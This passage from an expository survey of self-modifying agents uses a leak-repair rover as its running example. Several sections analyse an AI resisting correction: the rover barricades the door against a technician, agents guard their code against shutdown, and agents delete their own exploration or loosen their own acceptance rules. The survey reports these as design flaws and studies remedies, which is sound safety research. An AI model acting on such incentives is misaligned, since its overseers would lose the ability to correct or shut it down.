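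For realistic agents, suppose that the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal. Then whatever percepts arrive, and whatever policies the agent has installed by step $t$,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{t-1}\,\pi_t(h_{t-1})\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{t-1}\,\pi_1(h_{t-1})\big) .$$

The current policy chooses an action that is just as good, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have chosen.

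The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the rover is considering a controller that would act badly after some possible camera reading. By assumption, the rover gives every percept a positive probability, so installing the controller has strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy. An optimal rover therefore never installs the flawed controller, and anything it does install is also optimal, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

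Everitt, Filan and colleagues admit that one part of this result is close to a tautology, because they measure an agent's performance by its expected $u_1$-utility, which is exactly what a realistic agent maximises. The more useful part shows that every later policy is also safe, even if the agent breaks ties at random and rewrites itself at every step.

The theorem protects the agent's behaviour, though its utility function can still change. A realistic rover could replace its utility function with one that halves every utility, since the same actions would still be best. This change is harmless, and the theorem also allows useful ones, such as switching to a controller that makes the same choices with less computation. Designers also do not need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which would be hard to do without forbidding the useful changes too.

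Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012. His agent also chooses an action and a next policy together, and he showed that it never changes its policy if it changes only for a strict improvement. This condition settles every tie in favour of the current policy, which seems reasonable because rewriting a controller takes effort. The result therefore also covers the ignorant rover, which would keep its goal only because of the tie-breaking rule. A designer would want the stronger guarantee of the 2016 theorem, which rules out harmful changes by every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard showed only that one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged.

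Hibbard also explains why a result like this does not stop an agent from improving its beliefs. An agent cannot look ahead with its present model to find one that predicts better, because it would be judging the new model's predictions by the old one's. It has to find better models by looking back at its history, which the standard agent already does when it updates on percepts.

### What a realistic agent has to know

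The theorem assumes that a realistic agent knows what every modification would do to it. A real rover would have to learn this, and it might well run a command that erases its goal if it mistook the command for a camera update. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The theorem also assumes that the agent's initial policy is already optimal, so it does not cover an agent that rewrites itself to get better.

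Many learning algorithms do not meet the theorem's conditions. Everitt, Lea and Hutter point out that model-free agents, which learn what actions are worth without predicting their consequences, do not evaluate future scenarios with a current utility function. Q-learning has a different problem. It estimates an action's value assuming that the agent will act optimally from then on, so it does not account for changes to its own policy.

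The guarantee also covers only histories the agent's own choices can produce. A controller that a realistic rover installs might behave terribly after an action the rover would never take, but this makes no difference inside the model. If a technician drove the rover by remote control for a minute, however, its history would contain actions it had not chosen, and the theorem would no longer apply to what it did next.

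The most restrictive assumption is probably that an agent's utility function and beliefs do not depend on how it modifies itself. The rover's utility depends on what it does and sees, not on which controller it is running, and its percepts depend on its actions in the building, not on the contents of its file. Omohundro's self-referring utility function violates the assumption about utility. His retaliating agent violates the assumption about beliefs, because its neighbours treat it differently once they have seen its new goal.

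Suppose a second rover will share its charger only with rovers whose controller files commit them to helping it. Our rover would lose some working time by helping, but with the extra charge it would earn 0.7 a step by its present utility function. Rewriting its goal is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 7 = 6.9$, compared with 6 for keeping it. A realistic rover would therefore change its goal, because it judges the change by its present utility function, which is also why it refused before. The goal-preservation argument therefore works best for agents whose code nobody else can inspect.

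### When the world can read and rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau had dropped this assumption in 2011. In the first of their two papers that year, the environment could read the agent's code, and in the second it could also change it. Their agents are realistic in the 2016 paper's sense, because each judges the future by its present utility function and expects its future actions to come from whatever code it has at the time.

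Their *Simpleton Gambit*, as LessWrong describes it, is a thought experiment in which the environment offers an agent an extremely high reward if it first makes itself unable to do anything except some default action. An agent that maximises reward should accept. If the rover's utility is its reward and the offer is 1 a step forever, accepting has a value of $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$. If the offer might be a trick that leaves it with nothing, the rover should still accept whenever it assigns a probability above 0.6 to the offer being genuine. A realistic agent can therefore knowingly destroy its own ability to pursue goals if the reward is high enough.

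Once the environment can also write to the code, the agent can die, meaning that something replaces its program with one that no longer pursues its goal. Ring and Orseau define a "survival agent", which receives a utility of 1 at every step on which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a reward-seeking agent that can forge its own rewards and can be replaced only by a simpleton that earns nothing. This agent can keep its reward at the maximum as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as the survival agent's. A rover in this position would ignore the pipes and guard its controller file.

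The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict. It might look for a safe place and then forge the percepts that satisfy its goal. If it can't find one, it might actually pursue the goal. The knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as its designers intended, though the risk of death makes it more timid.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that the hedonistic agent in their 2016 paper might also become a survival agent. That depends on whether its utility continues after it is switched off, which they leave open. If the rover's utility is 1 in every possible future, including those in which it is switched off, it has no reason to prefer one action to another, and a technician can safely unplug it. It will resist being switched off only if that would end the stream of utility.

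In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that future systems would probably face a huge number of attempts to crack and modify them, and that source code is easier to tamper with than a brain. A dualistic agent cannot foresee such tampering, although it can foresee that a falling anvil would crush its sensors and motors.

### A goal that nobody can correct

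The environment that can rewrite the agent also includes people who want to fix a mistake. Suppose the maintenance office gave the rover the goal of tagging leaks and now realises that it should be repairing them. Measured by its present goal, the rover earns 0.6 a step now and would earn 0.2 a step after the correction. Letting the technician in is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.4$. If the rover can keep the technician out for good by barricading the door for one step, during which it earns nothing, this is worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, so a realistic rover barricades the door.

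Everitt, Filan and colleagues list this resistance among the drawbacks of their design. Their theorems don't strictly cover it, because they deal only with changes the agent makes to itself, but the calculation is the same once the rover can predict what the technician will do.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this and later work on reward tampering that if the people who enforce an agent's goal stand in the way of that goal, the agent has an incentive to change their behaviour, as it would with any other part of its environment. The paper also summarises the 2016 result as showing that self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent judges the future by its current utility function. This is slightly too simple, because the agent must also foresee what a modification will do. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but may still wreck itself because it lacks this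 foresight. "Harmless" also means harmless by the standard of the initial goal, which may itself be wrong.

A realistic agent may also stop its own learning. Some designs start with a rough utility function and revise it as the agent learns what people want. The agent judges these revisions by the rough function, so it expects them to lead to worse outcomes and has a reason to remove the part of its program that makes them.

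An agent can also delete its own exploration. Suppose the designers make the rover try a random route now and then, which by its own estimate lowers its earnings from 0.60 to 0.57 a step. Keeping the exploration is then worth 5.7 and deleting it is worth $0.57 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.97$, so the rover deletes it. If it has underestimated the route through the service hatch, it will now never find out. Ring and Orseau's survival agent can make a similar mistake. If it comes to believe that an action would make the environment delete its code for one step, it never tries that action again, so it cannot discover that the danger has passed.

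Correction can also lose its effect while the goal stays the same. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a tension between utility and learning in agents that can edit what they can represent, how they update, and which further edits they accept. An edit can raise performance now but weaken the conditions for later learning. For instance, a rover that once learned a general lesson about slow leaks from 20 corrected images might expand its vision system so much that it would now learn only about those 20 images. The office's feedback would have stopped working even though the rover had not resisted anyone.

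### Goals that accept updates

Everitt, Lea and Hutter group the main remedies under indifference, ignorance and uncertainty. An indifferent agent receives compensation for being corrected. The rover expects 2.4 if it lets the technician in and 6 if nobody comes, so a bonus of 3.6 on correction makes the two equal. The rover then has no reason to barricade the door, which has an expected value of only 5.4. With a bonus below 3 it would still barricade the door, and with a bonus of 4 it would have a reason to misbehave until somebody came to correct it. Even with a bonus of 3.6, the rover has no reason to repair the radio through which the office sends its corrections.

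An ignorant agent acts as if the correction will never happen. It calculates a value of 6 with or without the technician, so it does not resist. Researchers have shown that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense. But an agent that ignores all changes to its policy is also careless about accidents and plans badly. For example, it might begin a two-hour job a minute before the office is due to reassign it.

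*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the ignorance selective. The method starts from any goal, represented as a reward function and a discount factor, and constructs a version that accepts updates. It does this by using the policy that would be best if updates sent through designated channels left the goal unchanged. The rover would therefore plan as if a message from the office on the proper channel would not change its goal, and it would not spend a step barricading the door. A voltage spike is not a designated channel, so the rover would still predict the damage and shield its disk. This clearly improves on general ignorance, but it also makes the channel very valuable, since anyone who gained control of it could give the rover a new goal without resistance.

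*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes adding a goal about how the agent's other goals may change. One version steers the system towards stable goals, and another lets the goals keep changing at a moderate pace. The mathematics relies on the contraction mapping theorem, which says that if an operation always brings any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor, repeating it leads to a single fixed point. Suppose the rover's first revision shifts the weight it puts on saving charge by 0.1, and each later revision shifts it at most half as far as the one before. The total shift can then never exceed 0.2. However, in the basic form of the theorem the fixed point is the same wherever the process starts, so a rover could end up with stable goals that do not depend on the ones its designers chose.

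The remaining approach makes the agent uncertain about its goal from the start. The rover has a fixed goal of doing what the office wants and assigns probabilities to what that might be, so it doesn't need to replace a rough utility function with a better one later. Learning serves the goal it already has, so a realistic rover would protect its ability to learn. It would treat a command to stop as evidence that the office wants it to stop.

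This works only while the rover trusts the person who gives the command. Suppose that a job is worth 1 if the office really wants it and −1 if not, and that the rover gives the first case a probability of $p$. Going ahead without asking is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. If the rover instead asks a technician who gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, and does as the technician says, it expects

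$$p(1-\varepsilon) - (1-p)\,\varepsilon = p - \varepsilon .$$

Asking is better only if $\varepsilon < 1 - p$, that is, if the technician is less likely to be wrong than the rover. Everitt, Lea and Hutter report a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that an agent sometimes overrules fallible people. It is a feature if the rover's confidence is justified. But a rover that has become 99% sure of a wrong goal will listen only to a technician it expects to be wrong less than 1% of the time.

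## Self-modification when the agent cannot foresee its effects

A realistic agent keeps its goals partly because in the model it knows exactly what every modification will do. The rover does not know this, so if someone offers it a new controller file, it has to prove that the file is better, estimate its value from imperfect knowledge, or test it.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its initial software contains a problem solver, which could be any learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the resources each computation uses, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

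The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to the shorter ones.
2. Such a program can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software. The replacement may change anything in that software, including the proof searcher.
3. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which has the form

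$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1) .$$

4. If it is, and $t_1$ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the replacement at $t_1$.

The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the machine would do if it kept searching, including switching to any better replacement it would find later. Suppose switching now is worth 100, but waiting an hour would lead the searcher to a replacement that brings the total to 104, after subtracting the utility lost by waiting. The target theorem for the first replacement is then false, so a searcher with sound axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal", but this optimality is relative to the initial searcher. If the searcher would never find the better replacement, the machine can adopt the first one.

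A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove. Gödel showed that every consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but a rover would first be limited by what it knows about its environment. It might prove that a new route planner returns the same routes in half the time, because this follows from the code and the hardware. It could hardly prove that a new vision network detects more leaks, because that depends on what leaks look like in buildings it has never visited. Schmidhuber allows axioms about the environment, such as a set of possible probability distributions over percepts, but the proof's conclusion is then only as reliable as those axioms.

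### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises when the replacement will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* presents it as a question of trust. An agent "tiles" if it builds a similar agent, which builds another, and so on. The first agent needs a reason to believe that the later ones will keep to its goals.

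Suppose the rover is considering a successor that shares its axioms, $T$. The successor takes an action $b$ only if it proves in $T$ that $b$ is safe. Let $\varphi_b$ be the sentence "if the successor does $b$, the building stays safe", and let $\Box\varphi_b$ mean that $T$ proves $\varphi_b$.

1. The rover knows that the successor will do $b$ only if $\Box\varphi_b$.
2. The rover does not know which action the successor will choose, so it needs to establish $\varphi_b$ for every $b$ that the successor might choose.
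3. To get there from step 1, it needs $\Box\varphi_b \rightarrow \varphi_b$, which means that if $T$ proves the action safe, the action really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi_b \rightarrow \varphi_b$ only if it also proves $\varphi_b$ itself.
5. So the rover can approve the successor only by working out for itself that each of those actions is safe.

This defeats the purpose of building a successor that can think of things the rover cannot. The rover accepts every axiom in $T$, but it cannot prove in $T$ that whatever follows from those axioms is true.

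The obstacle affects one of Schmidhuber's own examples, in which the machine easily proves that it should double the speed of part of its proof searcher. A faster searcher is useful mainly because the machine will act on its proofs sooner, so to prove that the speedup is worthwhile, the machine must prove that the later rewrites based on those proofs will be good. Schmidhuber correctly points out that any proof of a target theorem already covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects, but this makes target theorems harder to prove. A machine with a limited lifetime could in principle check every proof that its successor would have time to find, but it would then have done the successor's work in advance.

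One partial solution is to give the successor weaker axioms. If the rover's system $T_{100}$ includes an axiom that everything $T_{99}$ proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses $T_{99}$. That successor can trust one that uses $T_{98}$, and so on, but the chain ends after 100 replacements.

Another approach, called parametric polymorphism, lets every generation keep the same axioms, which include a whole number $\kappa$ of unspecified value. Each agent proves only that the building will stay safe for $\kappa$ steps, and treats its successor's proofs as reliable for $\kappa - 1$ steps. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always build another like itself because it never learns anything about the size of $\kappa$. The comment names two kinds of agent that provably tile: satisficers, which accept any action that is good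 enough, and "meliorizers", which look for improvements on a fallback policy. Unlike a Gödel machine, neither tries to find the best action.

### Trust without logical proof

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this observation with three theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations.

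The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on the agent's behaviour, and not on how the agent produces it, then any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that does not. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its actions in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision.

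An agent that chooses one response at a time must trust its later decisions, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability $q$ to its other choice being green, then its expected payoff in dollars is $10q$ for green and $5(1-q)$ for red, so it presses red whenever $q$ is below 1/3. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green. The second theorem assumes that these cases never arise.

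The third theorem comes closest to solving the original problem. The agent knows that it will choose later actions by maximising expected utility, but not which actions those will be. It still never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that two requirements are met. Each modification must change the response to only one observation, and the agent must estimate the value of its later choice to be at least as high as it would if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the second requirement by showing that an error in this estimate can make self-modification look better by at most the size of the error. For the agent to stop modifying itself altogether, learning would have to reduce the error to zero.

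### How small errors grow

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) relax this assumption in four ways and calculate how much value the agent can lose in the worst case. Utility per step is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so the maximum discounted utility from any point onwards is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The last column of the table uses an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes this maximum 10.

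| Type of error | Bound on the loss from step $t$ onwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices are up to $\varepsilon$ worse than the best | $\min\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at first, 1 after 44 steps, 10 after 66 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 |
| Its predictions of the next percept are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma} - \dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 1.7 |
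| It uses $\gamma$ when the right discount factor is $\gamma^*$ | About $\dfrac{2(\gamma^*)^k - 1}{1-\gamma^*}$, where $\gamma^k = \frac{1}{2}$ | 87 out of a possible 100, if $\gamma^* = 0.99$ |

Only imperfect choice gets worse over time. At the first step, the rover discounts a loss at step $t$ by a factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$. It could therefore install a series of controllers that work normally for 66 steps and then idle forever. The discounted loss at the start is $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or just under 0.01, which is within the permitted error. But by step 67, the rover has lost everything it could still have earned. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same decline would take over 900 steps.

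A rover that couldn't modify itself might also idle from step 67. Tětek and colleagues rule this out by requiring such an agent to stay within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after every history, but they require this of the self-modifying agent only at the start. The result therefore shows that a guarantee about the first controller does not automatically extend to the ones it installs. They stress that they are describing the worst case, and the result does not show that self-modification usually makes agents worse.

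The other three kinds of agent optimise perfectly by a slightly wrong standard. Each new version still makes the best choices by that standard, so the loss stays constant, though it can be very large. For example, a rover with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ would rather earn 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards than earn nothing for seven steps and 1 per step for ever. If the right discount factor is 0.99, the rover loses most of the available value by choosing this way, whether or not it can rewrite itself.

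### When self-modification destroys the ability to learn

An agent that cannot calculate the value of a change might judge it by how well the new version fits the data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when such an agent can still learn reliably. The paper's standard for reliability is distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. For any desired accuracy and confidence, a fixed number of examples must be enough for the learner to get close to the best available hypothesis, whatever distribution the examples come from.

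Their main example uses polynomials. Suppose the rover learns to detect leaks from a pipe's pressure, rescaled to a number $x$ between −1 and 1. It reports a leak whenever

$$w_0 + w_1 x + \dots + w_d x^d > 0 ,$$

and it learns the weights $w_0, \dots, w_d$ from examples. With $d = 1$, the rule is a single threshold. Higher degrees let the answer switch back and forth up to $d$ times as the pressure rises.

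The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of hypotheses can label in every possible way. Here it is $d + 1$. A polynomial of degree $d$ can take any values at $d + 1$ points, but it can't alternate between positive and negative over $d + 2$ points, because that would take $d + 1$ sign changes.

Now suppose that pipes leak exactly when the pressure is below −0.2, and that the rover has 20 examples, two with the wrong label. The correct threshold gets 18 right. A polynomial of degree 19 gets all 20 right, but it would do so for any labels, so its perfect score is no evidence that it can detect leaks. A rover that raises $d$ by one whenever doing so seems to improve its utility could reach degree 19, and could keep raising $d$ as more data arrived.

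Wang and colleagues prove that the agent's ability to learn in this sense survives self-modification if and only if the set of all hypotheses it could reach has finite VC dimension. The rover therefore needs an upper limit on $d$. Changing the method of fitting the weights does no harm, since it leaves the set of hypotheses unchanged. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because the versions in a series could each contain very few hypotheses but together contain every possible one.

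The boundary is exact, but its practical meaning is less clear. The proof that an agent will cross it assumes a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity, which few designers would choose. Any real machine is also on the safe side of the boundary, because a file of $N$ bits can encode at most $2^N$ different classifiers, which limits the VC dimension to $N$. For a one-gigabyte controller file, the limit is 8 billion, so the rover could still learn in principle but might need billions of examples. In practice, the important quantity is capacity relative to the amount of data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn far better than worst-case bounds predict.

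### The two-gate rule

Their proposed safeguard sets two conditions for accepting a change. Let $\hat{R}_V$ be the error rate on a separate validation set, $m$ the number of training examples, and $\mathcal{G}$ a set of hypotheses that the designers fix before looking at the validation data. The new version must satisfy

$$\hat{R}_V(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau) \quad\text{and}\quad H_{\text{new}} \subseteq \mathcal{G}, \ \ \text{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \le K(m) .$$

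Here $H_{\text{new}}$ is the new version's set of hypotheses, $K(m)$ is the limit on capacity, $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having, and $\varepsilon_V$ is the most by which a validation error rate is likely to differ from the true one. If $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ is 0.01, the validation error has to fall by at least 0.05. A fall from 0.20 to 0.15 means that the old version's true error was at least 0.18 and the new one's is at most 0.17, so the true error has fallen by at least 0.01. The rover can accept only a limited number of such changes, at most ten if its true error starts at 0.20 and the best possible is 0.10.

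The capacity limit lets the rover use the same validation set for many changes. Reusing the set requires a value of $\varepsilon_V$ that holds for every hypothesis in $\mathcal{G}$ at once, and this value grows roughly with $\sqrt{K(m)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of validation examples. Without the limit, the rover could still confirm a single change with fresh validation data, but each later change would need new data or some other safeguard against reusing the old.

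Both the theorem and the rule assume that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The rover's data would break this assumption because successive images of a pipe resemble each other, the rover chooses where to look, and its repairs make leaks rarer. Wang and colleagues suggest that limiting capacity may still help in such cases, but the proofs would need different statistical tools.

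The rover must also be unable to weaken the rule. If it can edit the file that contains the two conditions, it may gain by loosening them. The designers can make that file unchangeable, or require every edit to preserve the capacity limit, but then something has to enforce this requirement. Wang and colleagues say they have not fully solved this regress.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tries each new version on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of versions to develop further. Its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

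Wang, Piękos and colleagues argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a high-scoring version of an agent is not always a good starting point for further improvement. Their system therefore judges a version by how well its descendants perform. The system used the small language model GPT-5 mini to develop an agent that, when run on the larger GPT-5, matched the best human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite.

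*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer systems that also guard against changes that fix some tasks but break others. HarnessX checks for failures on tasks the agent used to solve. Self-Harness accepts a change only if total performance rises on at least one of two sets of tasks and falls on neither. MOSS asks the user for approval before installing a new version and can restore the old one.

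The harness consists of the prompts, tools and code around the language model, and the order in which the agent uses them. In the process that Cai and colleagues study, the agent can change any part of the harness, but the language model, the measure of success and the rule for accepting changes stay fixed. A rover of this kind could rewrite its instructions for reading a pressure gauge but could not retrain its model or change how the office scores a repair. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* favours research that assumes a fixed "meta level" of this sort, because useful properties might then be easier to prove.

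The earlier theorems apply only partly to these systems. The Löbian obstacle does not block them, because they don't require proofs, but they also lack the Gödel machine's guarantee. They have something like the validation half of Wang, Dorchen and Jin's rule. The capacity half is much harder to apply, because it needs a computable limit that remains valid when the agent changes several parts at once, and finding one is an open problem. Validation could also miss Tětek and colleagues' worst case, because a controller that works for 66 steps and then idles will pass any test that lasts 60 steps.

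### When to adopt a changed harness

Cai and colleagues' theory fits these systems more closely. It divides the effect of a change between tasks that the agent currently fails and tasks that it currently completes. Let $Z$ be the current failure rate, $L$ the amount that the change adds to average reward through the failed tasks, and $\delta$ a limit on the average size of the change in reward on the others. Average reward is certain to rise if

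$$L > (1 - Z)\,\delta .$$

If the rover fails 40% of its jobs and $\delta$ is 0.05, then $L$ must exceed $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$. The full rule also allows for errors in measuring these quantities. Cai and colleagues call this rule "Two-Gate" too, although it limits changes in performance instead of capacity.

The rule rejects every change once the agent's average reward is high enough. Suppose the rover earns an average reward of 0.94 out of 1 and fails 6% of its jobs, with $\delta$ at 0.05 and a total measurement error of 0.02. The rule can approve a change only while average reward is below $1 - 0.94 \times 0.05 - 0.02 = 0.933$, so it now rejects even real improvements. A second rule can approve improvements at higher rewards because it subtracts only the losses that testers measure, not the largest loss that $\delta$ allows. But smaller improvements take more testing to confirm. For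 a fixed failure rate, halving the gap between the rover's reward and a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of test runs in the worst case.

These guarantees concern average reward on tasks drawn from a known distribution. If the reward is a poor measure of what users want, the rule can accept a harness that serves them worse. Cai and colleagues can extend the guarantees to users' actual preferences only where they can limit how far the reward differs from those preferences.

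They tried the approach on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, with three methods of generating changes and 96 attempts for each. In repeated tests, between 26% and 39% of the attempts appeared to meet a target of $L \ge 0.05$ and $\delta \le 0.5$, but the original validation had approved only 2 of the 288. The target is loose, since by the inequality above it guarantees an overall improvement only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its tasks. Still, further runs showed with 95% confidence that one of the rejected changes raised average reward on the test problems by at least 0.055. The original validation had estimated its $L$ at 0.146, but with only 48 tasks the lower confidence limit was 0.038, below the required 0.05.

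## Whether a modular architecture fits a formal model of an agent

A coding agent can change its harness one part at a time, but most formal models describe only the behaviour of the whole agent. To apply these models' theorems to a modular agent, an engineer has to decide which module corresponds to which term in the equations. The table gives the most natural matches for LeCun's and Sifakis's designs.

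| Module or entry | Closest formal object | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Belief update, from $b$ to $b'$ | Partial |
| World model | Transition probabilities, $T$ | Good, if it predicts probabilities for each action |
| Cost module, value system | Reward or utility function | Good while its weights stay fixed |
| Actor, planner | Policy, $\pi$ | Good |
| Configurator, proactive module | Self-modification: choice of the next policy or utility function | Partial |
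| Norms | None | A penalty or a ban comes closest |
| Authority | None | A change in $T$ comes closest |

The second row depends on what the engineer means by "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several uses of the term, including predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. A video generator that doesn't take the rover's actions as input cannot supply $T(s,a,s')$.

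The configurator and the proactive module might not modify the agent. If a fixed rule sets new cost weights for each task, the rule and the weights together form one unchanging policy. An agent whose POMDP includes the battery in its state needs no separate module to generate the goal of recharging, because the best policy already sends it to the charger when that is worthwhile.

Norms are harder to fit into the formal model. Suppose the rover can save time by crossing a server room. In one building this is against the rules and brings a fine of 0.2, while in another it is allowed for a toll of 0.2. The reward functions are identical, so the best policy is too. For Sifakis the cases differ, because crossing is prohibited only in the first building. Removing the action from the rover's options doesn't capture the prohibition either, since the rover could then never break the rule. Qin and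 colleagues restrict actions in this way. Their runtime enforces permissions outside the agent's own logic, so engineers can change what a robot may do without changing its skills.

Transition probabilities also don't distinguish authority from other kinds of influence. A rover with the authority to order another rover to move has the same transition probabilities as a rover whose horn startles others into moving just as often.

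### Testing the first row

Perception is supposed to correspond to the belief update, but the update also needs the world model. The robot in the row of four cells became surer of its position after a second move, although it saw the same thing as before. The observation only ruled out the goal cell. The rest of the change came from the world model's prediction of the move's effect.

The output of perception may not be a belief either. LeCun's perception module produces an estimated state, whereas a POMDP planner needs a probability for every state. Suppose the rover's perception module outputs only the name of the more likely room. The output is "room 1" whether the readings favour that room by one or by two. If each look reduces the reward by 0.05, the best policy is to look again when the margin is one and report when it is two. A planner with no memory cannot distinguish these cases.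 If it reports as soon as it receives a name, its average reward is 0.75, compared with 0.79 for the best policy.

If a planner with a memory receives "room 1" after two looks in a row, it could work out that the lead is now two. The agent as a whole then has the right belief, but no single module contains it. The first row of the table is therefore true of only some designs, so an engineer has to check what passes between the modules.

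### Estimating first and acting second

Engineers often design the estimator and the controller separately. According to *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), this doesn't reduce performance in a broad class of problems if the estimator passes on the full probability distribution over states. The main requirement concerns which data the controller has when it acts, and a rover that remembers all its readings and actions meets it.

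A much stronger separation holds for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Under this separation, a Kalman filter first computes the best estimate of the state, and the controller then acts exactly as it would if that estimate were the true state (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*).

Suppose the rover estimates that it is 2 m past the pipe, with a variance of $\Sigma$. It moves by $u$, and its cost is $u^2$ plus the square of its remaining distance from the pipe. The expected cost is

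$$u^2 + (2+u)^2 + \Sigma .$$

The best move is $u = -1$, whatever $\Sigma$ is. Over several moves, the argument also requires that the rover's moves don't affect its later uncertainty. In a linear system they don't, because the rover knows how far it told its wheels to go and can subtract this from later readings. A full proof is harder because a nonlinear controller can make the signals non-Gaussian. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) points out that some early treatments overlooked this.

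The two-room rover cannot use this stronger separation because it has to act to learn where the fault is. If the fault's location were known, looking would only waste charge, so a controller designed for a known state never looks. That controller reports whichever room the estimator rates more likely. The two rooms are equally likely at the start, so it scores 0.5.

Sattar and colleagues show that separation can fail even if the system stays linear and only the sensor changes. In their model, the strength of the signal depends on the action. For example, suppose the rover estimates that it is 3 m past the pipe, with a variance of 4, and will make two moves, $u_0$ and $u_1$. Its cost is $u_0^2 + u_1^2 + x_2^2$, where $x_2$ is its final distance from the pipe. Between the moves it gets one reading,

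$$y = (1+u_0)\,x_0 + z ,$$

where $x_0$ is its starting position and the noise $z$ has variance 1. The standard controller chooses $u_0 = -1$, which cancels the signal and leaves only noise. Its expected cost is 7. Moving by either −0.43 or −1.57 instead gives the rover a usable reading and lowers the expected cost to 6.36. The standard choice is the worst one in its neighbourhood, as Sattar and colleagues prove it can be.

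A rover could even lose its sensor readings permanently if the sensor works only while the rover moves. Once the rover estimates that it is at the pipe, the standard controller keeps it still, so no reading ever corrects the estimate. Sattar and colleagues prove that the estimation error stays bounded if enough of the sensor's signal is independent of the rover's actions. In their simulations, the standard controller was also optimal when its chosen action was far from the one that stops the sensor from working.

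### Signalling to a later self

In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen found a different failure, in which the noise is Gaussian, the cost function is quadratic and the sensor is ordinary. Two controllers act in turn, and the second does not know what the first observed.

The rover could face this problem if it lost its memory halfway through a job. Suppose it starts at a random distance from the middle of a corridor, with a standard deviation of 5 m, and knows its position exactly. It makes a first move $u_1$, which carries a penalty of $0.04\,u_1^2$, and then restarts with no memory of where it was. It measures its new position with a standard error of 1 m and makes a second move towards the middle, which carries no penalty. It then receives a penalty equal to the square of its final distance from the middle.

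If both moves are linear functions of what the rover observes, the lowest possible cost is about 0.96. The rover can reduce this to about 0.40 by first driving to a spot 5 m left or right of the middle, depending on which side it started on. The two spots are 10 m apart, so after the restart the rover can almost always tell which one it is at. The first move helps mainly by giving the rover information it can use after the restart.

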